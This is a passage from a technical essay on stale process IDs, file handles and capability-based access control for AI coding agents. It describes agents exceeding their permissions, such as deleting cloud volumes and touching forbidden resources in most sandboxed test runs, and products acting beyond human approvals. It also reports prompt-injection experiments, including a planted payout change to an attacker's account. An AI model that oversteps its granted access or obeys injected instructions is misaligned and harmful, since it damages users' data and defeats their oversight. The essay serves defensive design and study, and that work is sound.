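A process keeps its number for life and cannot get it back after exiting, so the server must have had 4182 from launch until the start-time comparison. The runtime opened the pidfd during that interval, so the pidfd refers to the server. If the server exits after the comparison, the signal fails and reaches no other process. If the runtime instead made the comparison before opening the pidfd, the server could exit between the two steps, and the pidfd could refer to its successor. Signaling by number after the comparison leaves a similar gap.

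Even a program written to use pidfds may not get them. The pidfd system calls are newer than much of the software agents run on, and a sandbox can block them. Go's standard library checks whether the calls work and, if they don't, signals by process ID instead. A developer who relies on the library to use pidfds should test whether it does so inside the container where the agent will run.

### Process handles on Windows

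When a program starts another on Windows, the system returns a handle and a process ID. According to Microsoft's *process handles and identifiers*, the handle remains valid until the program closes it, even if the process has ended. Windows also keeps the ID reserved during that time. Raymond Chen (2011) explains in *When does a process ID become available for reuse?* that anyone with a handle may still ask for the exit code, so the system has to keep the process object and the ID that belongs to it.

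Linux, by contrast, can reassign 4182 while the runtime holds a pidfd for the old server, as in the table above. On Windows, keeping the handle open also protects commands that use the number, such as one the agent types into a terminal, because the number can at worst refer to a process that has already finished.

A parent's open handles keep a finished child's ID reserved, but they also prevent the system from cleaning up after the child, according to Microsoft's *PROCESS_INFORMATION structure (processthreadsapi.h)*. A runtime that starts thousands of commands and never closes a handle would accumulate thousands of dead process objects until it exits. Windows programs can also request a handle for an existing process by its ID, with the same risk as `pidfd_open`.

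### What happens at a restart

Descriptors and handles exist only while a process holds them. If the runtime crashes, the kernel closes its descriptors, but a server the runtime started may keep running. The restarted runtime then has a job list on disk but no reference to the server. It can recover one by the procedure above if it also saved the server's start time and the boot ID. Alternatively, a supervisor program can start the servers and hold the references while the runtime restarts, although the supervisor could crash too.

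Another answer is to kill the server when the reference to it closes, so that no orphan is left to find. Brauner proposed an option for this in early 2026. If a parent creates a child with this option, the kernel kills the child as soon as the last copy of the original pidfd closes. Corbet reports that Torvalds, who leads Linux development, objected because a user could create a program with higher privileges than their own and kill it in the middle of a sensitive operation. Horn, another developer, doubted that this mattered much, since users could already kill such programs in other ways.

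The version that Torvalds accepted in April, for Linux 7.1, addresses the objection by letting an ordinary user have a child killed in this way only if the child can never gain higher privileges. Linux kernel's *kernel/linux.git/fs/pidfs.c, branch v7.1.8* (2026) also shows that a second pidfd opened by number doesn't keep the child alive, but a copy of the original does, even if another child inherits that copy by accident.

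This works well for a test runner or a temporary server, but much less well for a server that the developer wants to keep using after the agent crashes.

### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

A pidfd keeps the runtime on the right process only if the runtime uses it. The agent can still run `kill 4182` in a shell, and the kernel will let it signal any process owned by the same user. This kind of permission, which a program has because of the user it runs as and can use on anything it can name, is called *ambient authority*. The access token in the PocketOS case similarly let the agent delete any volume in the account by giving the volume's ID.

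The standard argument against ambient authority comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler stored in a directory called SYSX and give it the name of a file for debugging output. The compiler also counted which features of the programming language people used and wrote the results to a file called STAT in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The company kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file called BILL.

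A customer learned the name of the billing file, BILL, and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The customer had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the request, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler was a *confused deputy*, a program that someone can get to use its own authority on an object they have no right to affect. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds that none of them works. The compiler can't reject files in other directories, since customers often want their output there. It can't reject everything in SYSX, because some people have a right to write there, and the directory didn't have that name when the programmers wrote the code. It could reject just BILL, but then someone would have to update the compiler for each new sensitive file.

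Tymshare found a partial solution, a system call that let the compiler choose whose authority to use for each file. The compiler would open STAT with its own authority and the debugging file with the customer's, so the request to write to BILL would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of permission had nothing to do with files. By then, the rule for deciding whether a program could open a file had grown to fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

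Hardy traces the problem to the separation between knowing which file to write and having permission to write it. The customer supplied the file's name, and the operating system supplied the permission separately. He proposes using a *capability*, a single reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and the customer would pass it one for the debugging file. The customer has no capability for BILL, so can't pass one. The compiler needs neither file's name and doesn't have to decide whose authority applies.

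Hardy worked for Key Logic, which sold a capability-based operating system, so his claim that such systems turned out smaller than their rivals should be treated with some caution. His argument doesn't depend on his experience, since anyone can follow how the permission and the name came together. Web browsers later had the same fault. A malicious page can make a browser send a request to the user's bank, and the browser attaches the user's login cookie. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from the security company Semgrep, predicts that AI agents will make confused deputies more common.

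At Tymshare, BILL referred to the same file before, during and after the accident, so a check for identifier reuse would have found nothing. The accident with process 4182 is similar in that the kernel receives a number with no authority attached and acts on it with all the permissions of the developer's account. If the agent's only authority were a capability for the development server, it could not harm the database by using a wrong number.

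### Four ways to obtain a reference

The *object-capability model*, whose roots go back to work by Dennis and Van Horn in 1966, turns Hardy's solution into a general rule. A program can affect an object only by sending a message through an unforgeable reference to it, and it can obtain a reference in only four ways:

- **Initial conditions.** The program has the reference when the system starts. A runtime might begin with references to the project directory and a test database.
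- **Parenthood.** The program creates the object. When the runtime starts the development server, it receives the only reference to it.
- **Endowment.** The program's creator gives it the reference at birth. The runtime can create a test runner that has a reference to the test database and to nothing else.
- **Introduction.** Another program that holds references to both sides passes one on. The runtime can later send the test runner a reference to the server.

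A program can't get a reference by guessing a number or reading a path in an old transcript. The test runner can't reach the developer's own database unless a program that has a reference to the database passes it along. A reviewer can therefore trace references to set an upper limit on what the test runner might damage, without reading its code. That limit holds only if programs have no other way to reach an object, and most programming languages provide one. A Java program, for instance, can normally open a file by giving its path.

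A file descriptor is unforgeable even though anybody can write the digit 7, because the kernel looks up the number in a table that belongs to the calling process and that only the kernel can fill. If another process uses 7, it reaches whatever its own table holds under that number, if anything.

### Capsicum

Watson, Anderson and colleagues (2010), in *Capsicum*, showed how to add this model to an existing Unix system, and FreeBSD adopted their design. A program opens the files and connections it needs, then enters *capability mode* with a single call. It then loses access to machine-wide namespaces, including file paths and process numbers, and can use only the descriptors it holds or receives from other processes. Neither the program nor any process it starts can leave the mode.

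Ordinary descriptors allow too many operations for this purpose. A program that opens a file only for reading can still use the descriptor to change the file's permissions. Capsicum therefore puts a descriptor in a wrapper with a list of permitted operations, chosen from about sixty. A program can make a weaker wrapper from one it already has, but never a stronger one.

A descriptor for a directory gives access to everything beneath it. With a descriptor for `/lib`, a program can open `libc.so.7` but not `/etc/passwd` or `../etc/passwd`, where `..` means "one level up". Capsicum rejects every path containing `..`, even one that would stay inside the directory. If it only stopped lookups from climbing above `/lib`, two cooperating programs could get around the rule. One could move a subdirectory out of `/lib` while the other's lookup was inside it. The next `..` would then lead to the subdirectory's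 new parent without passing through `/lib`, where the rule applies.

Processes get descriptors too. Closing the last one ends the process, the behaviour that Linux added as an option sixteen years later.

Capsicum added little delay. Operations through a wrapped descriptor took about 0.06 microseconds longer, or 10% for the quickest call tested. The compression program `gzip` needed an extra 2.4 milliseconds to start its sandbox, whatever the size of the file. Sandboxing the Chromium browser with Capsicum took about 100 lines of new code, compared with some 22,000 for its sandbox on Windows. That comparison slightly overstates Capsicum's advantage, because Chromium's developers had already divided the browser into separate processes.

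Adapting a program to Capsicum could be hard even when few lines had to change. The network monitor `tcpdump` needed only a two-line change to enter capability mode, but then it could no longer turn network addresses into names, because a library tried to open a configuration file by its path, which that mode blocks. The sandboxed `gzip` at first ran faster than the original because the researchers had forgotten to pass the compression level into the sandbox, so it was doing different work. They consider this difficulty of programming the largest problem with Capsicum and similar designs.

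Hardy thought that capabilities had to be the foundation of a system, and that adding them to older mechanisms, as Capsicum does, could combine the disadvantages of both. Capsicum's results count against the strong form of that view, at least for programs that open everything at the start and then process it. Capsicum suits a coding agent's shell much less well, because nearly every command there contains a path or a process number, and even starting a program normally means looking up its path.

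### Taking a reference back

An owner who hands out a reference may later want to withdraw it, which is difficult in Unix. The kernel checks a file's permissions when a program opens it, so programs that already have the file open can keep reading and writing after the owner removes the permission. Unix has no general call for taking back a descriptor that another process has received.

The usual solution in capability systems is an intermediary object. Suppose the runtime wants to let a test runner use the test database for one task:

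1. The runtime creates a small forwarding object that holds the reference to the database.
2. It gives the test runner a reference to the forwarder only.
3. The test runner sends its queries to the forwarder, which passes them to the database and returns the results.
4. When the task is over, the runtime tells the forwarder to discard its reference.
5. Any further query from the test runner produces an error, while other programs continue to use the database.

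The forwarder can also narrow the permission, for example by passing on read queries and rejecting writes. If the test runner has shared its reference with other programs, they lose access when the test runner does.

*Revocation* of this kind works only if the developer has planned for it. Adding a forwarder changes nothing once the test runner has a direct reference to the database. If a query returns a reference to one of the database's tables, the test runner can keep using that table after the runtime has shut off the forwarder, unless the forwarder wraps everything it returns in further forwarders. The developer must also decide what happens to a query that is still running when access is revoked.

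A forwarder that has lost its object should stay empty permanently. If a developer saved effort by reusing it for a new database, every program that still held a reference to it would act on the new database without any sign that something had changed.

### Unforgeable references to the wrong object

A reference can be unforgeable without being bound to one instance. Suppose a storage service gives an agent a token that lets its holder delete `reports/q3.csv` until 6 p.m. The service signs the token digitally, so nobody else can alter it or make another. At 2 p.m. a colleague deletes the file and uploads a corrected report under the same path. At 3 p.m. the agent presents the token. The signature is genuine and the token hasn't expired, so the service looks up the path and deletes the corrected report.

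The token proved that the agent had permission to delete a file named `reports/q3.csv`, but it didn't identify the specific file. If the service had included the file's generation number in the signed text, the request would have failed.

A reference can also identify exactly one object without showing that the requester has a right to act on it. Process number 4182, together with its start time and the boot ID, identifies a single process. But any program that can list processes can read these values and put them in a request, so they don't show that the requester has a right to stop the process.

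| Reference | Can a program make it up or copy it from text? | After a new object has taken the name or number, it leads to | Does it carry permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path or process number | Yes | The new object | No |
| Process number with start time and boot ID, if the runtime checks them | Yes | Nothing | No |
| Signed token that names a path | It can copy a token, but not create one | The new object | Yes |
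| Signed token that names a path and a generation number | It can copy a token, but not create one | Nothing | Yes |
| Linux pidfd | No | The original process, or an error | No, the kernel still checks the sender's permission |
| Windows process handle | No | The original process | Yes, with the rights chosen when the program opened it |
| Open file descriptor | No | The original file | Yes, for the kind of access chosen at opening |

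By this measure, a pidfd is a handle but not a full capability. It identifies which process receives the signal, but the ordinary rules about user accounts still determine whether the sender is allowed to send it.

A reference inside a program can depend on a name that gets looked up again later. Many database libraries give a program a connection object and silently reconnect if the connection breaks. The program keeps the same object, but the library reconnects by address and port. If a different database now listens there, the program's next query goes to that database. Whether a reference stays attached to one instance depends on every lookup beneath it, including those the programmer never sees.

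The kernel reuses descriptor numbers quickly because it assigns the lowest free one. PostgreSQL developers debated the Windows equivalent, handles, in a mailing-list thread hosted by Postgres Pro (2006). One preferred handles to process numbers to avoid races. Another objected that a handle is also an integer, and the reply was that Windows doesn't reuse it until the program closes it. On both systems, then, a descriptor or handle is guaranteed to refer to the same object only while the program keeps it open.

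A runtime can reintroduce the reuse problem if it keeps a descriptor's number after closing the descriptor. Suppose the development server crashes and the runtime closes the server's descriptor, number 7, but leaves that number in its job list. The agent then starts a long build, and the kernel returns descriptor 7 for the new process. When the agent later asks the runtime to stop the old server, the runtime signals through descriptor 7 and kills the build, because the kernel correctly delivers the signal to the process that the descriptor now refers to.

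Watson and colleagues worried about a related mistake in Chromium, where the browser and its sandboxes relied on fixed descriptor numbers that another part of the program might already be using. Capsicum instead lets each component register its descriptors by name and look them up inside the sandbox.

The runtime can fix this by keeping the descriptor number inside a job object that erases the number in the same step that closes the descriptor. Any later request for that job then fails because it finds no descriptor. This is easier to get right than the original problem because only the runtime can close or reassign its descriptors, whereas any program on the machine can start the process that receives number 4182.

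## Giving handles to a model that can only write text

The runtime can hold a pidfd for the development server, but the model can only write text, and it can write any text, including the number of a descriptor it never received. The runtime can solve this the way the kernel does for file descriptors, by keeping pidfds and open files in a *handle table* and showing the model only a label for each entry.

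### How a handle table works

Each entry in the table holds a label, the real reference, the operations the agent may perform, and a mark that shows whether the entry is open or closed. Every session has its own table. For the development server, the procedure runs as follows:

1. **Issue.** The model calls a tool named `start_job` with the command `node server.js`. The runtime starts the server, receives a pidfd, chooses a label that it has never used before, such as `job-k7f2`, and stores both in a new entry. It returns only the label to the model.
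2. **Use.** The model calls `stop_job` with `job-k7f2`. The runtime looks up the label in the table of the session that made the call. If the entry is open and permits stopping, the runtime sends the signal through the pidfd.
3. **Close.** When the server exits, or when the agent should no longer have access to it, the runtime erases the pidfd from the entry, closes the pidfd and marks the entry closed. The label stays in the table.
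4. **Reject.** If the model presents `job-k7f2` again, the runtime finds the closed entry and returns an error such as "this job ended at 9:30". It sends no signal.

A runtime that handles several tool calls at once also needs a lock, so that it can't close an entry between looking up the label and using the reference.

The label has to meet three conditions. The runtime must never issue it again. A simple counter is enough while the runtime keeps running, but if the counter starts again at `job-1` after a restart, an agent that resumes yesterday's conversation can stop today's first job. The runtime can save the counter to disk or use random labels. If it draws n random labels of k bits each, the probability that any two are the same is roughly

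n² / 2^(k+1).

For 10,000 labels, that is about 1.2% with 32 bits and about three in a trillion with 64 bits.

The label must also work only in its own session. If all sessions shared one table, an agent in one project could stop another project's server by writing the wrong label. With separate tables, a model that invents a label can reach only objects that its session already has. The label therefore doesn't need to be secret, just as a file descriptor number doesn't. If the agent starts a helper agent, the runtime should give the helper an empty table and copy in only the entries it needs. This is called "introduction" in the object-capability model.

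Finally, the label should be useless outside the table. `kill job-k7f2` produces an error in a shell, but a label such as `pid-4182` contains a process ID that the model could pass to `kill` directly.

A model can still pick the wrong label or miscopy one. The table also doesn't help if a label's entry holds only a name, such as the path `reports/q3.csv`, because that path can later refer to a different file even though the label can't be reassigned.

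### PORTICO and access that ends with a subtask

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools. It issues labels of this kind and withdraws them when the agent no longer needs them. In the paper's example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting over from `src/api.py` to `src/serialization.py`. A contract fixed before the task begins gives the agent access to the first file and its test from the start, allows access to the second file on request, and forbids access to a file of packaging notes.

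Access to the second file goes through four stages:

1. **Request.** The agent asks for access to `src/serialization.py`. Its request can only select a rule that is already in the contract, however good a reason the model gives.
2. **Grant.** PORTICO creates handles with labels such as `g0001:r1` and offers them to the model on its next turn. It doesn't read or change the file yet.
3. **Invoke.** The agent reads or edits the file by presenting a handle. PORTICO checks that the handle belongs to this task, that the grant is still open, and that it covers this file and this kind of access.
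4. **Close.** When the tests pass, PORTICO closes the grant before it considers the agent's next call. It removes the handles from the model's options and rejects them if the model presents them anyway.

Only tests that PORTICO itself started can close the grant in this way. If the model just writes that the subtask is complete, the grant stays open. To get access again, the agent needs a new grant with new handles, which PORTICO issues only after an outside event such as a new phase of work or a person's approval.

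For the main experiment, Santos-Grueiro built a comparison system that gave the same access as PORTICO at the same moments but never withdrew it. In ten runs of each system, the agent tried to reread a file after the subtask had ended. PORTICO rejected all ten attempts, and the comparison system allowed all ten. In six other cases, a script used a handle once and then tried to write through it after closure. PORTICO carried out none of these writes, while the comparison system carried out all six. The result was the same in six cases where Qwen3-Coder 30B, an openly available model, used a handle properly and then received a malicious instruction to use it again.

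These results follow almost directly from the designs, since a system that never withdraws access will accept an old handle. Santos-Grueiro describes the scripted write test as a check that the program conforms to its protocol. The test shows that the code works in the scripted cases, but not how often agents try to use old access. The results also depend on every tool call going through PORTICO and on its catalogue correctly describing what each call affects.

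PORTICO hides closed handles from the model and rejects attempts to use them, but only the rejection has a clear effect. In one set of 20 runs, a version with the same checks but a broader list of options also prevented every forbidden action, blocking 84 attempts compared with PORTICO's 67. In another set, it blocked 39 attempts and PORTICO blocked 48.

Withdrawing access can keep agents from finishing tasks. On coding tasks that needed temporary access, agents finished 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO, compared with 180 of 185 under a fixed list of permitted tools and paths. In a supplementary test on real software projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of contract and model, while a system that kept access open succeeded in all 42. Some contracts closed access too early, and some agents didn't ask for it again. Each grant also requires an extra model turn.

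A PORTICO handle refers to a path. If another program deletes `src/serialization.py` and creates a new file there while the grant is open, the handle should reach the new file. That is usually right for source code but wrong for an agent that wants to delete one particular job's log. The paper reports no test of such a replacement. It treats a handle as stale when its permission has ended, though the file may be the same. Process 4182 is a different case because the permission is still valid but the original server is no longer running.

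### Agent libOS and the last check before an operation

Zhang's Agent libOS is a runtime that separates seeing a resource from having permission to use it. In Agent libOS, a capability is a record that the runtime keeps, listing a type of resource, the permitted operations and, where needed, an expiry time or a maximum number of uses. When an agent creates an object in the runtime's own memory store, the runtime can give the agent a handle to that object.

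Before an operation on a file or an outside service, the runtime works out exactly which resource the request refers to, checks permission and saves a record of what it is about to do. Immediately before it contacts the file system or service, it rechecks the permission and any changeable facts that the operation's developer has declared, which can include the target's state. For remote tools, the runtime also compares a digest of the tool's specification and the generation number of its registry with the values it recorded earlier, so it can detect whether a different tool has been put under the same name.

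If the runtime crashes during an operation, it treats the outcome as unknown after restarting unless the service can confirm what happened. Because it doesn't automatically repeat the request, it also avoids deleting a new object that has taken the name of a deleted one.

Zhang reports no unauthorised effects in 119 cases and no false denials in 119, with all 33 tasks completed. A separate evaluation with real models covered 42 runs, and all 12 runs in its main set were safe and completed their tasks. Zhang presents the real-model results as describing the tested configuration, not as general rates. The 119 cases come from controlled tests, not a random sample of real use, and even in a random sample of that size, zero failures would be compatible with a failure rate of about 2.5%.

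The design also has a large trusted part, which includes the runtime, the Python interpreter, the database, the operating system, the adapters for outside services and the person who approves requests. Some of the adapters run as ordinary programs with all the rights of the user's account. Zhang does not claim that Agent libOS provides a secure sandbox.

Agent libOS normalizes each file path before checking permission, so it treats `src/../config` and `config` as the same path. But a matching path doesn't guarantee that the file is the one the agent saw earlier. The final check can catch a replacement only if the developer of the file operation has declared something that distinguishes the two files. The runtime can distinguish its own memory objects more easily because they have identities and version numbers.

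### Fresh permission for an old name

In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) describe a system that issues a signed token for each permitted tool call. The token specifies which agent may perform which action on which resource, in which session and for what purpose. A separate program verifies the token before passing the call on. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The system also refuses the payment if the recipient's name comes only from an untrusted source, such as a document the agent has read.

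A 30-second token lifetime doesn't protect against identifier reuse that happens before the token is issued. Suppose an agent learns about `reports/q3.csv`, a colleague replaces the file at 2 p.m., and the agent asks to delete `reports/q3.csv` at 3 p.m. If the policy allows the deletion, AgentCap issues a new token for that path, and the storage service deletes the colleague's report.

The AgentCap experiments concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads. On AgentDojo, the collection of office tasks on which TOCTOU-Bench is based, AgentCap lowered the share of successful attacks from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. Without an attack, it lowered the share of tasks completed by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Each figure comes from a single run.

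AgentCap rejected all nine test attempts to widen delegated authority or use it in an unrelated session. These tests, the most relevant to handles, support the rule that a reference should work only in its own session. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao report no test in which a new object took over a resource's name.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that pass work to other agents. The system keeps a table of grants under identifiers that agents can't forge. Each entry records who holds the grant and which earlier grant it came from. Withdrawing a grant also withdraws every grant derived from it, so a helper agent that resumes after the user has cancelled the task can no longer act. A handle table needs the same rule if helpers receive copies of its entries.

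The researchers built 45 cases with malicious instructions. Two open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of them, and DelegateGuard blocked every one. But its grants refer to kinds of data and named destinations. If the owner of a permitted storage bucket abandoned it, a stranger could register its name, as watchTowr's researchers did with other abandoned buckets, and DelegateGuard would still allow the upload.

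Widely used agent frameworks don't provide even these checks by default. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but none checks by default whether the values the model supplies, such as an account number or an amount, are authorised.

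In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain ran a tool that changed the merchant's payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. The model's output was fixed in advance, so the test shows how the framework handles such a call but doesn't measure how often a model makes one. This is the confused deputy problem from Hardy's story of the compiler, because an attacker influences which account the model names and the application supplies the permission to make the change.

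Mellafe Zuvic proposes ScopeGate, which checks the values in each call against a list that a human operator has approved. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised attempts by an attacking model that could read the reasons for earlier rejections. An earlier version had accepted the value "not a number" as a payment amount because the usual comparison with the upper limit didn't catch it.

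The approved list still consists of identifiers, so if the payment service closed `acct_MERCHANT_001` and gave the same identifier to another merchant, ScopeGate would approve a payment to the new holder. The audit also shows that these frameworks pass the model's arguments on to the tool, so a developer who wants a handle table has to build it into each tool or add a layer that replaces labels with real references before the call reaches the tool.

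### A handle to one particular container

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, come closest to tying a model's label to an instance. They start from a different problem, in which an agent has permission to obtain something but receives more than anyone intended. For example, an agent might pay for a single read-only computer in the cloud and receive an administrator's credentials. The payment, price and delivery are all in order, but the agent shouldn't have those credentials.

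Their design puts a program called a broker between the agent and the provider. The broker quarantines every new resource, checks with the provider what it is, and decides whether the agent may use it. The agent gets an opaque handle only after the broker approves the resource. The record behind the handle includes the provider's identifier for the resource and a set of *epochs*, numbers that increase when the resource, the policy or a permission changes. If any epoch has increased since the approval, the handle no longer authorises anything.

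Zhu and Wang also separate closing an account entry from destroying the thing it refers to. A refund restores the agent's budget, but the credential the agent bought may still work, so the broker keeps counting the credential until the provider confirms that it is gone or permanently blocked. A handle table for processes needs a similar separation, because if the runtime closes the entry for a server that is still running, the agent loses its only safe way to stop the server.

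A test of the idea used Docker containers. The broker creates a container without starting it, reads its ID and settings, and issues a certificate for exactly those settings. It inspects the container again before starting it. All ten permitted configurations started, and none of the ten invalid attempts started a container. In a longer test with requests from parts of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, both legitimate sequences finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorised start command. The requests were scripted, so no model chose what to do. In a simulation of the broader design, the reference program accepted all 20 legitimate sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones.

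In some of the unsafe cases, a container's settings changed after the broker had issued the certificate, and the second inspection caught the change. It should also catch a replacement container with the same name, because the replacement would have a different Docker ID. A short gap remains between that inspection and the start command, because Docker doesn't take part in the broker's transaction. If the broker starts the container by ID, a replacement can't receive the command during the gap, but the original's settings could still change.

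### What each reference leads to

The table below compares how the systems handle one case, in which someone deletes an object and creates another with the same name while the agent still has permission. The third column is inferred from each system's design. PORTICO and AgentCap report no test of this case, and it is unclear whether the other four systems were tested on it.

| System | What the reference or check depends on | Likely result after a replacement under the same name | Delete-and-recreate test |
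|---|---|---|---|
| PORTICO | A file path | The handle reaches the new file | None reported |
| Agent libOS | A path for files, an object identity for the runtime's own memory | The new file, unless the final check covers something that distinguishes it | Unclear |
| AgentCap | The name of a resource | The token permits action on the new object | None reported |
| DelegateGuard | Kinds of data and named destinations | Data goes to the new owner of the destination | Unclear |
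| ScopeGate | Values on an approved list | The call goes through | Unclear |
| Zhu and Wang's broker | The provider's ID for the resource, with epochs | Refused, if the provider never reuses its IDs | Unclear, though they tested changed settings |

Adding such a test would take little work. For PORTICO, a script could obtain a handle to a file, delete the file, create another at the same path and then write through the handle. Before running it, the developer would have to decide which result is correct for the task.

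### An agent with a shell can still type the number

A handle table protects only operations that go through it, and most coding agents also have a general shell. The development server may print its process number when it starts, and `ps` lists the number either way. The model can then run `kill 4182`, which bypasses the pidfd in the runtime's table.

The designs above mostly leave this problem outside their guarantees. Santos-Grueiro covers only shell commands that PORTICO can inspect. Zhu and Wang exclude general shell access, direct network access and direct control of Docker from the part they evaluated. AgentCap, DelegateGuard and ScopeGate assume that the agent can't get around the program that checks its calls, and Agent libOS's guarantees don't cover operations that bypass its runtime. These assumptions are reasonable for an agent that manages customer records through a few fixed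 tools, but much harder to meet for one that builds and runs software.

One option is to replace the shell with typed tools, each with a fixed purpose and fixed inputs, such as `start_job`, `stop_job`, `edit_file` and `run_tests`. The model then has no field for entering a raw process number. The drawback is that somebody has to foresee everything the agent will need. Santos-Grueiro counts 15 failed runs under PORTICO in which the available actions didn't properly cover work such as creating a helper file or patching several files.

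An agent with only typed tools can still signal a process by its number, because `run_tests` runs the project's code, which the agent can edit with `edit_file`. If a test contains the Python line `os.kill(4182, 15)`, running the tests sends TERM to process 4182, just as the shell command would. A model is less likely to do this by accident than to type `kill`, but it may well write a clean-up script that contains the number. Removing the shell therefore fully solves the problem only if the agent can't run code it has written.

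Another option is to keep the shell but isolate it, usually in a container with its own process numbers and its own view of the file system. The developer's database runs outside the container, so no process number used inside can refer to it. The kernel enforces this separation for typed commands, scripts and test code alike.

Running the agent in a container limits the damage from a stale process number but doesn't prevent the mistake. Process numbers are still reused inside the container, especially after a restart, so a stale `kill` can stop the wrong test runner. That usually matters little, since the developer can rebuild whatever is in the container. Linux has also offered a lighter restriction since version 6.12, which lets a runtime start a shell that can't signal processes outside its own sandbox. The restriction also covers the shell's descendants, but any of these processes can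 still signal the wrong process inside the sandbox.

The drawbacks of isolation depend on what the agent needs from outside the container. If the application uses a database, the developer has to put a copy in the container or let the agent connect to the original over the network, and a connected agent can delete tables without sending any signal. If the container shares the developer's project directory, a wrong path can still destroy the developer's work, but if it has a copy of the files, somebody has to merge the changes back. The containers in Zhu and Wang's tests had no network, no shared directories and a read-only file system, so a coding agent could hardly install a package or save its work in them.

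A sandbox also treats everything inside it alike. In one set of Santos-Grueiro's tests, agents could reach forbidden but tempting resources. They broke the rules in every run with full access and in 86% of runs inside a sandbox that confined them to the workspace and blocked sensitive paths. The tasks were designed to provoke such mistakes, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use, but the tests show that confining an agent to a workspace doesn't protect one file there while the agent works on another.

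The remaining approach is to have the runtime inspect each command before the shell runs it. PORTICO works out which files, network addresses and Git operations a command involves and compares them with the agent's current permissions. If it can't classify a command, it rejects it or asks a person to approve it.

For `kill 4182`, the runtime could search its handle table for the number. At 10:00 the only entry with that number belongs to the crashed server and is closed, so the runtime refuses the command and the database keeps running. If the agent had started a test runner at 9:40 and Linux had given 4182 to that instead of the database, the number would match an open entry, and the runtime couldn't tell whether the command was meant for the old server or the test runner. It would have to reject any number that has belonged to more than one job in the session and ask for a label.

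Inspection works only as far as the runtime can interpret the command. In `kill $(cat server.pid)`, the number comes from a file that the shell reads later. With `./cleanup.sh`, the runtime may have to trace the number through several files. Santos-Grueiro checked the commands that came up in the experiments and makes no claim about shell commands in general. A runtime can also have the kernel pause each `kill` call so a supervising program can check it. This covers calls made by scripts too, but the supervisor receives only the final number and has no record of which process the model was referring to. It can confirm that the target belongs to the session, which prevents about as much damage as isolation does, but it makes the software more complicated and delays each call.

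| Reply | `kill 4182` typed by the model | The same signal from a script | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools and no shell | Not possible | Still possible if a tool runs code the agent can edit | The agent can't do work that nobody foresaw |
| A separate process and file namespace | Can reach only processes in the container | Can reach only processes in the container | Copies of files and databases, or shared ones that remain exposed |
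| Inspection of shell commands | The runtime can refuse it or ask for a label | Often missed | Blocked commands and requests for approval |
| Interception of signals in the kernel | Can reach only the session's processes | Can reach only the session's processes | More complicated software and some delay |

For a coding agent, the most practical arrangement is probably to provide an isolated shell for anything the developer can rebuild, and typed tools with handles for anything hard to replace, such as a live database or a cloud storage volume. The runtime then has to hold the credentials for those resources where the shell can't reach them. Otherwise, with an access token like the one in the PocketOS case, the agent can send a delete request from the shell using any volume ID it has seen, however carefully the runtime manages its handles.

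## Binding an approval to the exact action

Developers often want a person to approve an agent's riskier actions, such as deleting a storage volume. Suppose a manager approves deleting an old volume at 2:00 and withdraws the approval at 2:10, but the agent sends the request at 2:15. The agent's handle refers to the right volume and the data hasn't changed, so checks of the volume's unique ID and version both pass. The deletion is still wrong because the approval was withdrawn. It would be just as wrong if the manager had approved deleting a different volume.

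### Approvals that did not cover the action

Failures of this kind have occurred in widely used products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security advisories about Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. Each describes a fault, since fixed, in which the product made a lasting change that went beyond what a person or an operator's rule had allowed.

In 12 of the 17 cases, what the person saw or what the product recorded left out something important, and nothing changed between the approval and the action. OpenClaw, for example, reused an approval for a command in one directory when the agent ran the same command in another. It also let an approval for a run on one machine cover a run on another, and hid some of the arguments when it asked people to approve commands.

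In the other five, the approval stayed valid after the facts it rested on had changed. One fault let OpenClaw run a script that somebody had rewritten after a person approved it. Another let it work in an approved directory after a symbolic link was changed to point elsewhere. In a third, the approved command started a different program because of a change to PATH, the list of directories that a shell searches for a program by name. The link and PATH cases come closest to identifier reuse, because the approved name n stayed the same while b(n, t) changed.

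A name can also refer to the wrong thing even if nothing changes. A Claude Code user could approve a plugin at one fixed Git commit but get the newest version on a branch whose name was the same as the commit's ID. The fix compares the commit Git fetched with the recorded one.

The vendors classed four of the five changed-fact faults as time-of-check to time-of-use races, but none of the 12 others. A developer who looked only for races would miss most of these faults. The proportions don't apply to agents in general, because 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw and the selection rules included only advisories with a failure of this type.

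### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro's remedy, *commit-time authorization*, requires one complete and current justification for an exact change at the moment when the service makes it. A justification can contain five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What must be true at that moment | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The permission is still in force | The manager has withdrawn it |
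| Premise | The facts behind the approval still hold | Somebody has edited the ticket since |
| Dependency | The steps that had to come first are complete | A required test is still running |
| Binding | The permission covers exactly this target, operation and content | The manager approved a change to another ticket |
| Eligibility | The route by which the request arrives is still allowed | Somebody has cancelled that branch of the agent's work |

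A policy states which kinds a particular change needs. It must always require a grant and a binding, because a permission that is still valid for one action does not authorize a different one.

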